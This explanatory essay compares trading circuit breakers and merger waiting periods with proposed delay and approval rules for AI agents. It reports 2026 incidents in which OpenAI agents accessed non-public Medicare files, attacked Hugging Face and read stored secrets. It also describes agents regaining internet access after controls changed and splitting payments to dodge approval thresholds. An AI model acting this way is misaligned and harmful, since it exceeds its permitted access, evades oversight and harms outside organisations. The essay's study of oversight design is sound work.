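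In March, an appeal court refused to keep the new form in force during the government's appeal (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, *What's Old Is New Again*, 2026), and the agencies went back to accepting the old one. They then asked the public how to reduce the burden on harmless deals. The government said in the FTC's *Appellants' Unopposed Motion to Hold This Appeal in Abeyance* (2026) that it aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of the year. The court paused the appeal until 31 December 2026 (Gibson Dunn, *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule*, 2026). In November, companies were still waiting for the proposal.

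A shorter form for small deals could reduce the burden further. Wollmann suggests using one to extend notification to deals below the current threshold. A buyer could report its share of the local market in a few lines, and the agencies could ask for more only if that share was high. A dialysis company would then have to report buying a town's only other clinic, but most small businesses would have little to fill in.

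## Trading halts in automated markets

Exchanges halt trading when prices move very fast, in markets where software places many of the orders. A halt delays all trades for a few seconds, minutes or hours. Unlike a merger waiting period, which gives an authority time to study a deal and try to stop it, a halt doesn't require anyone to approve the trades that follow. Because a large fall triggers the halt, traders can see it coming and sell before it starts, which can make the fall worse.

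A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading in the whole market or in one company's shares once prices have moved by a set amount. The halt gives people time to find out whether a fall reflects real news or a mistake, such as an order with an extra zero. It also gives buyers time to arrive, since a broker may need to contact clients for instructions or more collateral, as *Critical Market Crashes* notes. And it can interrupt a loop in which one program's sales lower the price, which makes other programs sell.

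### US rules since the 1987 crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers a year later and have changed the thresholds several times since, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Adopted | Falls that trigger a halt | Length of the first halt |
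|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19% at the time) | 1 hour |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5% at the time) | 30 minutes |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | up to 1 hour |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes |

The 2012 rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, instead of the Dow. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

A threshold set in points represents a smaller percentage fall as an index rises. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow, only 4.5%, halted trading at 2:36 pm. When trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the next threshold, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, found that the Dow had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign that sellers were running out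 of buyers. Many in the industry suspected that the threat of an early closure had added to the selling after the first halt.

### The five-second pause in May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10% threshold for a trading halt, which in any case did not apply after 2:30 pm.

One fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500. Each minute, the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts at first, then sold them again, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, such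 a program would raise its sales from 900 to 2,700 a minute, even with no new buyers.

At 2:45:28 pm the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official CFTC and SEC report, found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices stabilised when trading resumed (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). The original seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore didn't work by stopping that seller.

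CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in that conclusion, and one event can't show what prices would have done without a pause, but the timing makes the explanation plausible. Five seconds is too short for most people to calm down or think, so any benefit probably came from interrupting the trading programs and letting buy orders build up.

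The pause covered only futures. From about 2:45, buyers also disappeared for some individual shares, a few of which traded at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Regulators and exchanges then tested a rule that halted trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule was later replaced by Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band of permitted prices for each share and can pause trading when the price reaches the edge.

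In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) used chance differences in the length of trading halts in 2011 to study their effects. They conclude that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share, but that in a falling market it helps stop trouble from spreading to other shares.

### China's two early closures

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after extreme price movements the year before. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 major Chinese companies, fell 5%, and the market closed for the day if it fell 7% (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2017).

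The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule. It reached the second, 7%, only seven minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt, and the market closed early. On 7 January the index hit both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

The rule gave anyone who wanted to sell a strong reason to hurry, because after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. American investors had faced a similar early closure in 1997. But prices might have fallen that far without the rule, since the market was already unstable and investors may have used the 15 minutes to absorb bad news.

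### Why expecting a halt can cause one

When traders sell sooner because they expect to be locked out, the price moves towards the threshold faster, as if the threshold were a magnet. This makes a halt more likely, which gives other people a reason to sell. Chinese couples who hurried to divorce before the cooling-off rule began were also avoiding a delay, but their hurry did not make the rule start earlier.

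Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this magnet effect. In the 2017 version, two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. This is reasonably safe while they can sell whenever the price falls, but they can't sell once the market closes, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay. They therefore won't hold shares bought with borrowed money during a closure. The pessimists have to take over those shares, and will do so only at a price they consider fair.

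Suppose the optimists think a share is worth $100 and the pessimists think it is worth $90. In an open market, the model's price is an average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists have 80% of the wealth, the price is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = $98

When the market closes, the price has to drop to $90, the pessimists' value. If each group had half of the wealth, the price would drop by only $5, from $95. The closure therefore does more damage when there are few pessimists, because the price has further to fall before they will buy.

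The optimists can foresee this drop, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. Their sales lower the price and bring the closure nearer. The effect is negligible when the price is far above the threshold and grows as the price approaches it.

Short halts are probably less harmful than the 2017 model suggests, because its market stays closed until the end of the day. The model also leaves out panics, errors and missing information, so a halt has little chance to help. In the published version, a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It is more likely to help if they trade mainly on irrational speculation than if they trade mainly to share risk.

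### What happened in March 2020

The current US rule first halted the market in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. It did so four times in ten days, each time after a 7% fall. The percentages below are changes from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
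| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group argues that trading on these days shows no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It points out that the index kept falling after each halt, so prices found a level that had little to do with the 7% threshold. The index also turned back before reaching 13% on 16 March, and after falling 6.1% on 11 March. These two reversals are reasonable evidence against a very strong effect, but the continued falls are not, because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall before a halt.

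The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold. But bad news overnight is the simplest explanation for three of the halts, which came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, after futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5%. The index approached the threshold gradually during the day only on 18 March, over about two hours.

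Chen and his co-authors tested their model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility often rises in falling markets even without a circuit breaker, so the most useful result is that its rise accelerated near the threshold. However, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days in those years, all between 9 and 18 March 2020, so the evidence from closest to the threshold comes almost entirely from one crisis.

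Findings on price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price, are also mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea, but also one by Arak and Cook that found prices tended to reverse in Treasury bond futures. Traders in those futures may have had less reason to hurry because they could still sell the bonds themselves.

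A magnet effect is therefore likely where a halt would stop people from trading for a long time, as in China. For the 15-minute US halts, the evidence is too limited to show whether the effect matters.

It is also unclear whether the 2020 halts helped. The Working Group concludes that they calmed the market, because prices became less volatile after trading resumed. But its members represented the exchanges that run the circuit breaker, and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms. The exchanges' global industry group reported similar results from its own study in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Extreme volatility also tends to subside without a halt. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction before the halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them.

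A better test would compare the four days with the 12 earlier days since 1962 when the S&P 500 fell at least 7%, nearly all without a halt. That comparison would still be imperfect because software did less of the trading then.

### Halts after economic news

Some circuit breakers adjust their limits as the market moves during the day. CME's version restricts how far a price can move within a set period, usually an hour, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) examined cases in which such limits halted E-mini trading just after the release of economic figures. They compared the price changes with those the news should have caused and found that prices mostly moved too far.

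Halts triggered by news delay a price change that needs to happen, because an automatic rule based only on prices can't distinguish a surprising inflation figure from a mistaken order. However, the news that triggers a halt is likely to be especially surprising, and prices might overshoot after such news even without a halt. Exchanges know when many official figures will be published, so they could widen the price limits for a few minutes around some releases and see whether prices overshoot less.

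### Choosing the threshold, the length and the warning

The threshold for a halt should be wide compared with the market's normal movements. Chen points out that China chose a tighter threshold than the United States, although its share prices are naturally more volatile. Regulators can also underestimate how often trading will halt if they rely on data from before the rule existed. If prices used to fall by 5% twice a year, a 5% threshold may trigger more than two halts a year, because the rule makes people sell earlier.

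A circuit breaker can also fail to trigger during a crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a market in which many trading programs sold at once, and the US trading pause for single large stocks did not trigger in any of 300 runs.

Traders have more to fear from a longer halt. Suppose that the value of shares typically changes by 1% in 15 minutes during a crisis, and that successive changes are independent. The typical change then grows with the square root of time, so it is about 0.07% over five seconds and about 3.7% over the three and a half hours of trading that Chinese investors lost on 7 January 2016, excluding any overnight change. Few people would rush to sell before a halt to avoid the risk of a 0.07% change, but many might if the typical change were 3.7%.

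A longer halt is worthwhile only if people learn something during it. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) tested halts in a laboratory market and found that they could worsen trading behaviour when investors had poor information. Similarly, Imas and colleagues found that an hour's wait helped only people who already knew the terms of their choice. Since October 2020 CME has reopened its share-index futures five minutes before the end of a 15-minute halt, so that share traders have a recent price to guide them.

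Halts also have to cover related markets, or traders will sell there instead. In March 2020, CME staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand roughly a minute after the halt began. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

Keeping the threshold secret would remove the fixed point that traders try to beat, but they might then fear a halt during any large fall. Exchanges would also find it harder to halt together. The trigger could instead be something other than the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect in a mathematical model, and Chen suggests looking for direct signs of disorderly trading. However, a volatility trigger could still halt trading after genuine news, the problem Winkelmann and Yao describe.

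The safest choice is probably a published rule with a short first halt and a wide gap before the next threshold. Traders would know when a halt was coming but lose little by waiting through it. The US rule leaves six percentage points between its first two thresholds, compared with two in China's, and closes the market for the day only after a 20% fall.

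## Delay requirements for the actions of AI systems

AI agents are systems that take actions through software tools, such as paying invoices or changing records. Some engineers and policy writers want to require an agent to wait, either for a fixed time or until a person approves, before it takes a consequential or irreversible action. This rule would be narrower than a trading halt, which stops every program in a market at once, after prices have already moved.

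A required delay before an AI system acts could occur hundreds of times a day, whereas a delay before a new model's release occurs once and gives testers time to look for dangerous abilities. Action delays could also cover models that a company uses only internally. Two serious incidents in 2026 mainly involved experimental models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, never intended to release, so a release delay would not have applied to them.

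### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Recent guidance mostly recommends human approval rather than a waiting period. *【Day 23】收不回來的動作，誰有權說不？* (beckiefang, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese IT site, summarises advice from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. OWASP recommends that a person confirm any high-impact action, and any action that deletes something, makes a payment or publishes something. An agent could refund a customer in store credit without approval, because the company can take the credit back, but it would need approval to send money to an outside account. OWASP also suggests limits that automatically stop or slow an agent, or call in a person, once it has used a tool too often or a running total has grown too large.

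The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, in stages from late 2027. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties depend on what a system is used for, so they don't cover every agent.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they run, then blocks them or asks the user. For internal research, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack says staff should pause an activity if monitoring software alerts them to it and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The agent can keep working in the meantime, so this is a deadline for the reviewer rather than a waiting period.

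Other proposals concern containment and emergency stops. On 13 October about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026). The article itself proposes requiring a second approver for consequential actions. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports that California's governor has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models.

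None of these rules and proposals sets a fixed waiting period before an agent acts, although a law or company policy elsewhere may. The evidence below comes from incidents, preliminary tests and practitioners' advice, not from a trial comparing agents that had to wait with agents that could act immediately.

### Whether an agent can cool down or think again

There is no evidence that software has moods that would pass during a waiting period. An agent with the same goal, instructions and information an hour later has the same grounds for acting. Its answer may differ on a second attempt because such systems are partly random, but it could make that attempt immediately.

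A cooling-off period would also have been poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test of their hacking ability, and it had trained the main one to be persistent. On 6 July, staff replaced internal software that agents had been misusing, but by 8 July agents had found another way to reach the internet. These may not have been the same running copies, but interrupting the work didn't remove the tendency to seek internet access.

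Waiting periods give people time to deliberate, but this reason for delay applies only partly to AI agents. An agent's deliberation depends on how much computation it uses, so it could examine a plan at length in one minute or sit idle for a day without examining it at all. If more checking is useful, a rule should require the checking directly.

More computation doesn't necessarily make an agent more careful either. OpenAI says its models used substantial computation to find a way onto the internet, so the extra effort went into the harmful plan. A separate model assigned to find objections may be more useful. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its Codex reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested sequence from the attack. But OpenAI has an interest in that result, and it doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged.

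Waiting can help an AI agent when new information arrives during the delay. For example, an agent might email a customer a day before deleting the customer's old files. This gives the customer time to object, but the delay helps only if the agent or someone else reads the reply.

The person who gave the instruction may still need time to cool off. A manager who has just had an argument might tell an agent to delete a colleague's work, or a frightened investor might tell one to sell everything. Without an agent, the manager might have needed an hour to find and delete the files, but an agent could finish in seconds. A short wait could give the manager time to calm down. It should start once the person has seen exactly what the agent will do, since the wait in Imas and colleagues' experiments helped only people who knew the terms.

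This argument supports a wait for only some instructions. A company that tells an agent to pay 500 suppliers every month isn't acting on impulse, so a wait before each payment wouldn't prevent a rash decision.

### Who bears the burden

When an agent has to wait, its user loses time and may miss a deadline, while the agent loses nothing. Users can respond by giving the agent wider permissions, switching to a product that doesn't wait, or doing the task by hand. All three are forms of substitution, and the first two leave the agent free to do the harmful act. Switching software is much easier than driving 50 miles to buy a gun in another state.

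Agents could also avoid a wait without planning to deceive anyone. If payments above $1,000 need approval, an agent whose training rewards finished tasks may learn to split a $5,000 payment into six smaller ones. Companies have tried to keep mergers below a reporting threshold for much the same reason. OWASP's limits on running totals would catch the split payments, but a known limit might encourage people to rush payments through before reaching it, as traders sell before a trading halt.

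### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Of the purposes a waiting period can serve, third-party review carries over best to AI systems, provided that someone reviews the action in time and can stop it. The two incidents show that practice can fall far short of that condition.

In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the access was unauthorised and apologises for the company's response. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. According to ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents released in parliament, the agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

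In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test.

| Event | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed breach | 19 June | 11 July |
| OpenAI linked the breach to its agents | by 12 August (54 days later) | 20 July (9 days later) |
| OpenAI contacted the owner about it | 10 September (83 days later) | 20 July (9 days later) |
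| Owner contained the breach or closed the system | 15 September (88 days later) | by 16 July (within 5 days) |

If the agent had waited 30 days before entering the Medicare portal, as merging companies do before they complete a deal, and nobody had looked, the wait would have ended more than three weeks before OpenAI noticed. A 24-hour wait, like the one for cryptoasset buyers, would have ended even sooner. But the time it took to notice these acts doesn't show how long a review takes, because nobody had asked staff to review them in advance. A rule that sent each act to a reviewer could have brought it to their attention within minutes.

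Sending a notice doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 35 hours later. If the agency had been given 24 hours to review a proposed act, the time would have run out before anyone saw the request. The portal stayed online for another four days while staff confirmed the weakness and discussed the effects of closing it.

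A reviewer also depends on what the notice contains. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, and the agency rated the incident as low impact. OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

People may not recognise a danger even when they are looking. On 5 July, six days before the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed unusual activity in the internal software that agents were misusing and opened a security investigation. They rebuilt the software, but the agents' activity continued. Barings, a British bank, had a similar failure with a human trader. Its auditors warned that Nick Leeson controlled the records of his own trades, but managers failed to act promptly, and his hidden losses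 destroyed the bank in 1995, as Observer recounts.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, but if it is right, staff who acted on the alert could have prevented the breach without a general waiting period.

The strongest reason to add a wait is that stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Gulf News gives the example of a payment, which may still go through after the agent stops if another system has already received the instruction. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the first alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. Staff can replace stolen keys, but some harms, such as the publication of a medical record, can't be undone.

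### Whether the rule would have covered these acts

A waiting rule has to specify which acts it covers, and the Medicare breach would have been easy to miss. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a software company's guide, lets an agent read information and write drafts freely, and requires approval only for acts with outside effects. An agent looking up health spending appears to be only reading. The agent's behaviour became dangerous when it went beyond public data, so the rule would need to be triggered by that change rather than by the task description.

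The agents in both incidents were already acting outside their limits. An agent could likewise ignore a waiting rule that it can switch off or that exists only in its instructions. PromptQL therefore recommends that the agent only submit a proposal, and that a separate program carry it out after approval. This gives more protection only while the agent has no other way to perform the same act. A waiting rule therefore works only if the agent's access is restricted, and in many cases restricting access may be a better use of money than the rule itself.

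### How much work the reviews take

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and its software holds 2% of them for review. If each of the 200 reviews takes six minutes, they take

200 × 6 / 60 = 20 hours

If a person had to review 200 AI actions a day at six minutes each, the reviews would take 20 hours a day, enough work for two and a half full-time reviewers every day, including weekends. One reviewer working eight hours could finish 80, so the backlog would grow by 120 a day. After five days, 600 actions would be waiting, and a rule meant to delay each action by minutes would delay new ones by more than a week.

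The company could hire more reviewers, hold fewer actions or review them faster. Suppose two of the 10,000 actions are harmful, the software holds 90% of harmful actions, and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. Suppose also that a six-minute review catches 80% of the harmful actions it covers and a 30-second review catches 20%. These figures are invented.

| | Six-minute review | 30-second review |
|---|---|---|
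| Reviewers' time per day | 20 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Cost per day | $1,200 | $100 |
| Harmful actions stopped per day | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Cost per harmful action stopped | $833 | $278 |

The quick review lets through nearly three times as many harmful actions as the careful review, although it looks like better value. The careful review stops 1.08 more harmful actions a day for an extra $1,100, so it is worth having if each one would cause a loss of more than about $1,000. That probably justifies spending six minutes on a large payment, but not on a customer email that might be slightly wrong. The calculation leaves out the cost of delaying about 198 harmless actions, which could be the larger cost if users need the results quickly.

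Reviewing every action of a real AI agent can take one person months. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. At six minutes each, reviewing them all would take 1,760 hours, or 44 working weeks. A reviewer who recognised the attack early would not need to read the rest, but would need the power to stop the whole activity instead of refusing one action at a time.

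OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. At the average rate of the July attack, agents would take roughly 150 actions in that hour.

### Reviewers who approve too quickly

Frequent requests may also make reviewers careless. Darinor's *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026), a post on a security company's blog, argues that a decision people make carefully on Monday becomes a reflex by Wednesday if they face it fifty times a day. This is plausible, especially when nearly every request is harmless, but the post's claim that people click through by the tenth request is not based on measurement.

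Official guidance is more cautious about what human review can achieve. beckiefang reports that, according to the US standards agency NIST, people and AI working together get inconsistent results. In perceptual tasks, for instance, AI can amplify human biases and lead to worse decisions than the person or the AI would make alone, while a better arrangement can improve on both. OWASP lists overloaded reviewers as a distinct threat and warns that an agent can invent convincing reasons for a request.

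PromptQL recommends short proposals that a reviewer can approve "in seconds", with the target, the exact change and the reason on one screen. This saves the reviewer from searching for basic facts. But the agent supplies the reason, so a reviewer who reads only the proposal is partly relying on the agent to report its own mistakes. For serious actions, the reviewer should also be able to check the facts independently.

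Requiring a minimum reading time would not ensure that reviewers pay attention, because they could leave the screen open and do something else. The refusal rate doesn't reveal much either, since a rate of 1% may mean that the agent is very reliable or that the reviewers are inattentive. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky suggests simulations in which an agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes one of the terms. A company could plant such requests among real ones and measure how many its reviewers catch.

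Tsipursky also argues that an approval should cover only the exact transaction shown on the screen and should soon expire. If the agent later changes the supplier or the price, it should have to ask again. This is a good reason not to require a long fixed wait after approval, since prices and stock can change in the meantime. Under Medicaid's sterilisation rule, signed consent similarly expires after 180 days.

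If nobody responds to a request for approval, it can either expire or go ahead. PromptQL recommends that unanswered requests expire. That is safer for a payment or a deletion, because the user can usually ask again. It would be a bad default for an agent that orders a hospital's medicines, because a missed order could do more harm than a mistaken one. Such a system needs a second reviewer who takes over when the first doesn't respond.

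### Urgent work

Some actions are valuable only if they happen quickly. OpenAI argues that security teams need AI that can repair weaknesses "at machine speed", because AI also helps attackers find them faster. A compulsory wait would delay defenders' repairs without slowing criminals' attacks. If a repair normally takes an hour and the rule adds a day, a system stays open to attack for 25 hours instead of one.

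Acting quickly is not always safer, however. A faulty repair can shut down a service that people depend on, and an agent might misread normal activity as an attack. Services Australia's staff had good reason to consider the consequences before closing the portal, though they took too long overall.

An exemption could cover protective acts that people can easily reverse. An agent could disconnect a server or suspend an account immediately, but would need approval to delete the server's data or replace its software. Even a reversible act may do harm, since disconnecting a server may disrupt a hospital's work. The exemption should therefore depend on the act's possible effects rather than on whether the agent labels it urgent.

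After the attack, OpenAI introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it repaired the weaknesses, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. A company can therefore slow its experiments while it works faster on its defences, although this is easier when the experimental model has no paying customers.

### Competitors that don't wait

A company whose agents wait may lose customers to one whose agents act immediately. Companies also bear only part of the harm from their agents' mistakes. Hugging Face and the Australian government, for example, had to deal with mistakes made by OpenAI's agents. For both reasons, voluntary waits are too short from the public's point of view. A legal requirement for all companies would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, and liability for harm to others would reduce the share of the harm that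 companies leave to others.

Large customers could act before legislators do. Observer suggests that these customers agree on minimum requirements for suppliers, as far as competition law allows, and that insurers make safeguards a condition of cover. Cyber insurers did this when they required companies to use a second login check. That precedent is encouraging, but the check takes only a few seconds, whereas a 24-hour wait could remove much of the reason for buying an agent.

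Competition is a stronger argument against delaying every action than against delaying a few. If 98% of actions go ahead immediately, a competitor that never waits gains little on ordinary work, but it may gain a lot if the remaining 2% includes the most profitable actions, such as large trades. A domestic rule would not constrain criminals or foreign competitors that don't operate in the country, so it could reduce accidents at companies that comply without doing much to prevent deliberate attacks.

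### What a trial would have to separate

The case for delaying an AI system's action so that a person can review it is reasonably strong where the action is irreversible, affects outsiders and is rare enough for people to examine properly. The case for a fixed wait without a reviewer is much weaker, except where the person giving the instruction may soon regret it. Neither conclusion determines how long the wait should be.

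A company could test whether delays help, with or without review, by randomly assigning its agents' high-stakes tasks to four groups. In the first, agents would act immediately; in the second, they would wait an hour with no review; in the third, they would act as soon as a reviewer approved; and in the fourth, they would need approval and also wait the full hour. If the second group did no better than the first, waiting alone would not have helped. If the fourth did no better than the third, the company could let agents act as soon as they had approval.

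The company would have to run the trial in a simulation or with planted errors, because real disasters are too rare to give a usable count and too harmful to allow. It would also have to measure all the resulting harm, including harm from tasks that users moved to another tool to avoid the wait. A count of refused requests would leave out that harm, just as a count of gun suicides leaves out suicides by other methods.
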